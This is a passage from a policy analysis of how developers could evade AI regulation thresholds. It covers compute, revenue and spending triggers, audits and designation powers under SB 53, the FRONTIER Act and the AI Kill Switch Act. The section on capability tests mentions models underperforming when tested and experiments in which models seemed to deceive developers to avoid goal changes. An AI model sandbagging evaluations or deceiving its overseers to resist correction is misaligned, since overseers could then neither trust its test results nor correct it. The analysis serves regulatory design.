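If a duty applies only to developers that meet criterion A and criterion B, escaping either is enough. If it applies to developers that meet A or B, they have to escape both. Let *a* and *b* be the costs of escaping each criterion, and suppose that escaping one doesn't help with the other. The cost of avoiding the duty is then

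- the smaller of *a* and *b*, if the rule says "and"
- *a* + *b*, if the rule says "or".

Adding a condition with "and" never makes a rule harder to avoid, because a developer still needs to escape only one of the conditions. Suppose staying below a compute threshold would cost a developer $50 million and staying below a revenue threshold would cost $5 million. The developer could avoid an "and" rule, which applies only above both thresholds, for $5 million. Avoiding an "or" rule, which applies above either threshold, would cost $55 million.

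Legislators join thresholds with "and" rather than "or" because this spares more harmless cases. Suppose six developers exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, five exceed only the compute threshold and four exceed only the revenue threshold. An "and" rule covers six developers, while an "or" rule covers all 15, including small research groups and software companies with modest models.

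American export controls show how much the choice between "and" and "or" can matter in a rule. The 2022 limit covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both calculating speed and connection speed, so Nvidia escaped it by slowing its chips' connections alone. The 2023 version covers chips that meet any one of its tests, and to stay below it Nvidia had to give up most of the calculating speed.

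AI laws mostly join their conditions with "and". The Carnegie Endowment notes that most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and the revenue thresholds. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the House in July, also combines several conditions. It would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

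A developer has to meet every condition in a row to be covered:

| Rule or bill | Computing | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, most duties | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in the previous year | No condition |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months |
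| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million worth | At least $500 million from the system in the previous year | No condition |

The conditions a rule sets determine which companies escape its heavier duties. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act applied these duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company with yearly revenue of $100 million and AI spending of $2 billion would have escaped them under the draft but not under the July bill. A company that spends $3 billion of its investors' money and has no product to sell would escape them under both. Anthropic's June proposal would cover such a company, because either high revenue or high research spending would be enough.

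Neither House bill is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the FRONTIER Act was waiting in committee and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

### Updating the threshold

Updating a threshold mainly corrects for drift. People can still aim at the new figure, as Japanese carmakers did when their weight steps moved.

Updates can also come too slowly. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust who the law covered, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The FRONTIER Act would give such a power to an under secretary of commerce, who would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and give 180 days' notice of a change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports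 that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If that continued, training compute would grow 32-fold in two and a half years, which is about the longest allowed gap between reviews plus the notice period.

The bill would let the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though it requires the under secretary to consider improvements in training methods. Raising the thresholds would help if they came to cover harmless models, but not if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

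The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials revise its definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking account of what AI systems can do. Its compute condition would also change automatically with the market price of computing. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million pays for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If prices halved, the threshold would double to about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations for a reason unrelated to safety. However, using the market price would prevent a developer from getting below the threshold by negotiating a discount.

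*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using capability tests to decide where to set the compute threshold. If tests found dangerous abilities in models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, regulators would have a reason to lower a threshold of 10²⁶. This would work only if someone tested models below the current threshold.

### Designating cases below the threshold

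Bunching just below a threshold is weaker when the regulator can also designate individual cases, as the European Commission can with AI models, because staying below no longer guarantees an exemption. Suppose staying below saves a developer $5 million in compliance costs but makes its model worth $4 million less. If the exemption is certain, the developer gains $1 million by staying below. If there is a 30% chance that the regulator will designate the model anyway, the expected saving falls to $3.5 million, and the developer does better to train the model it wanted.

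Such a power can cost a company money without deterring it. Nvidia designed and sold the H20 chip despite the US commerce secretary's warning, and lost billions of dollars when the government finally required a licence. A threat of designation probably changes what companies build only if it is credible and can be carried out quickly. The regulator also needs staff who can find dangerous cases below the threshold, and developers have to plan without being sure which duties will apply.

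### Unannounced audits

Unannounced audits reduce measurement gaming because people can't prepare for them. Some American air monitors ran only every sixth day, and the EPA published the dates, so cities could clean their air on those days. Choosing the dates at random and keeping them secret would require no more samples, though it would make staff's work harder to plan.

Audits deter violations only if the chance of detection and the penalty are high enough. Legislators reduced SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. With a 10% chance of detection, a violation would cost at most $100,000 on average. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 200-day violation could cost $200 million, or $20 million on average with the same chance of detection.

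AI regulators also have little to check companies' figures against. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that all three jurisdictions it compares rely on companies to report their own compute and have no independent technical means of verifying it.

The FRONTIER Act would give the licensed organisations access to very large developers' unredacted records at any time. But each developer would choose the organisation that audits it, which gives an auditor who wants to keep a client a reason to be lenient. The companies that tested European cars had a similar incentive because carmakers paid them. The bill would require licensed organisations to be independent of the AI industry and government auditors to report on that independence every year.

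### Keeping part of the criterion vague

A regulator can also leave people uncertain about what it will measure. Bevan and Hood compared this to an unseen exam, in which students are safest if they study the whole syllabus. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) worked out when the benefits of this uncertainty outweigh its drawbacks. In their model, an employer wants effort on two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier.

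Suppose the worker has ten hours and earns £6 an hour for either task. He earns £60 however he divides his time, so he does only the easier one. Now suppose a coin toss decides which task pays £10 an hour and which pays £2, and he doesn't learn the result until he has finished. If he does only one task, he is equally likely to earn £100 or £20, an average of £60. If he splits his time equally, he earns £60 for certain, so he has a reason to do both if he dislikes risk.

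The opaque scheme exposes the worker to more risk, which the employer has to pay him to bear, unless he divides his time exactly equally between the tasks. Ederer and colleagues prove that in their model the opaque scheme can still beat every transparent one if the worker only slightly prefers one task, or if he strongly dislikes risk and the employer measures performance accurately. A transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task he prefers, if he doesn't dislike risk enough to do both tasks, or if the employer has little need for both. These results assume that pay is proportional to measured performance once the worker knows the rates.

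The case for secrecy may be weaker for large AI companies, because their investors can spread risk across many businesses and so may mind risk less than a single worker would. The examples that Ederer and colleagues discuss also show the harm from transparency more clearly than the benefit of secrecy. For instance, American law schools gamed a published ranking formula by admitting fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, but that doesn't show that a secret formula would have worked better.

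The main objection to vague rules is that people must be able to know whether a rule applies to them. It would be unfair to fine a developer $1 million a day for failing to guess that it was covered. Vagueness can also burden the wrong companies, because a cautious start-up may stay far from an uncertain line while a richer company pays lawyers to work out how close it can safely go. Defenders of vague standards reply that precise rules encourage people to satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose.

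Regulators can avoid much of this conflict by stating clearly who is covered while keeping their checks unpredictable. An AI law could specify exactly which developers it covers and which dangers they must guard against, while the regulator keeps test questions and inspection dates secret. A power to designate developers can't give them the same certainty in advance, but the regulator can explain its reasons and allow time to comply before any penalties begin.

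### Covering companies instead of models

A law can also apply to a developer as a whole, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. Such a company couldn't avoid the law by using a smaller model or by moving compute from training to inference. If it had to report regularly on all its models, it would also gain nothing by calling a new model an update of an old one.

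Companies could respond by splitting into parts that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one. They also think evasion would be obvious, because only five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Both House bills count affiliated companies together. But the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate refers only to control through an intermediary, so on a literal reading it could exclude a subsidiary that a developer owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a company's lawyers would notice it.

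A spending threshold also gives companies a reason to relabel their costs. The FRONTIER Act counts AI spending regardless of how a company treats it in its accounts. It totals spending over 36 months, so delaying a payment from December to January achieves little. But it includes spending on security and evaluation, so a developer close to the $1 billion threshold could stay below it by cutting safety work. Excluding those costs would remove this incentive but give companies a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work.

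Revenue thresholds have different weaknesses. The AI Kill Switch Act counts only revenue that the system itself earned in the previous calendar year, so a new system starts out uncovered, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2*. A system released in March that earned $2 billion by December would be covered only from January. If its developer then replaced it with a model that counted as a different system, the new one would be exempt for another year.

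That bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others. Lieu presented it as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, but one of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased, so the bill as written might not have covered that model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law based on company size could miss a small developer's dangerous model, and admit that they don't have a very good answer to this problem. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules because the most advanced systems would create new risks.

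### Using capability tests as the trigger

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, while the public still relies on developers to find out what their models can do. The abilities are also hardest to measure during training, when some of them may first appear.

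A developer could also test its model badly without falsifying anything. The model in the earlier example solves a type of problem in one attempt out of five. If the duties begin at a 50% success rate, a developer that allows one attempt reports 20% and stays exempt, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success as a solution reports 89%. A rule would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, and regulators would have to update these as users find better ways to use models.

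The model itself might underperform if it detects that it is being tested. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, it could learn to do this without anyone intending it. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention preliminary experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though researchers disagree about how well these experiments predict behaviour elsewhere. Independent testers can prevent a developer from choosing easy tests, but they can still mistake a model's deliberate failure for inability.

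Some proposals compare models with their rivals instead of testing for particular dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. This definition would automatically keep up with progress. But a developer planning a model can't know what its rivals will release, so it might not know whether the law would apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that some systems could be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores.

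### A simple compute filter with stronger checks behind it

Heim and Koessler's plan avoids several of these problems by using compute only to select which models need testing and basing precautions on the test results. The duty to test begins before anyone knows the results, so a developer can't escape it by not looking for dangerous abilities. If that duty is light, the developer also gains little by staying below the threshold.

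The FRONTIER Act follows this approach only in part. Its heavier duties depend on money, so a small company could avoid the yearly audit even if tests showed its model was dangerous. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk only if it had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. To reach dangerous models below that threshold, the government would need the power to designate them.

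The checks also have to continue after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls compute thresholds a useful first screen, but finds that none of the existing regimes it reviews imposes duties based on inference compute. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report when a developer changes a model's deployment in a way that calls for a fresh risk assessment, for example by adding a major feature. Regulators could also require a new report when a developer lets a model reason for much longer.

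Light first duties would also reduce the burden of a low compute threshold. The regulator would examine more harmless models, but each would require little work from its developer, and fewer dangerous models would escape testing. This argument fails if legislators later attach heavy duties to the same low threshold, because those duties would burden many more developers and give them a much stronger reason to stay below it.
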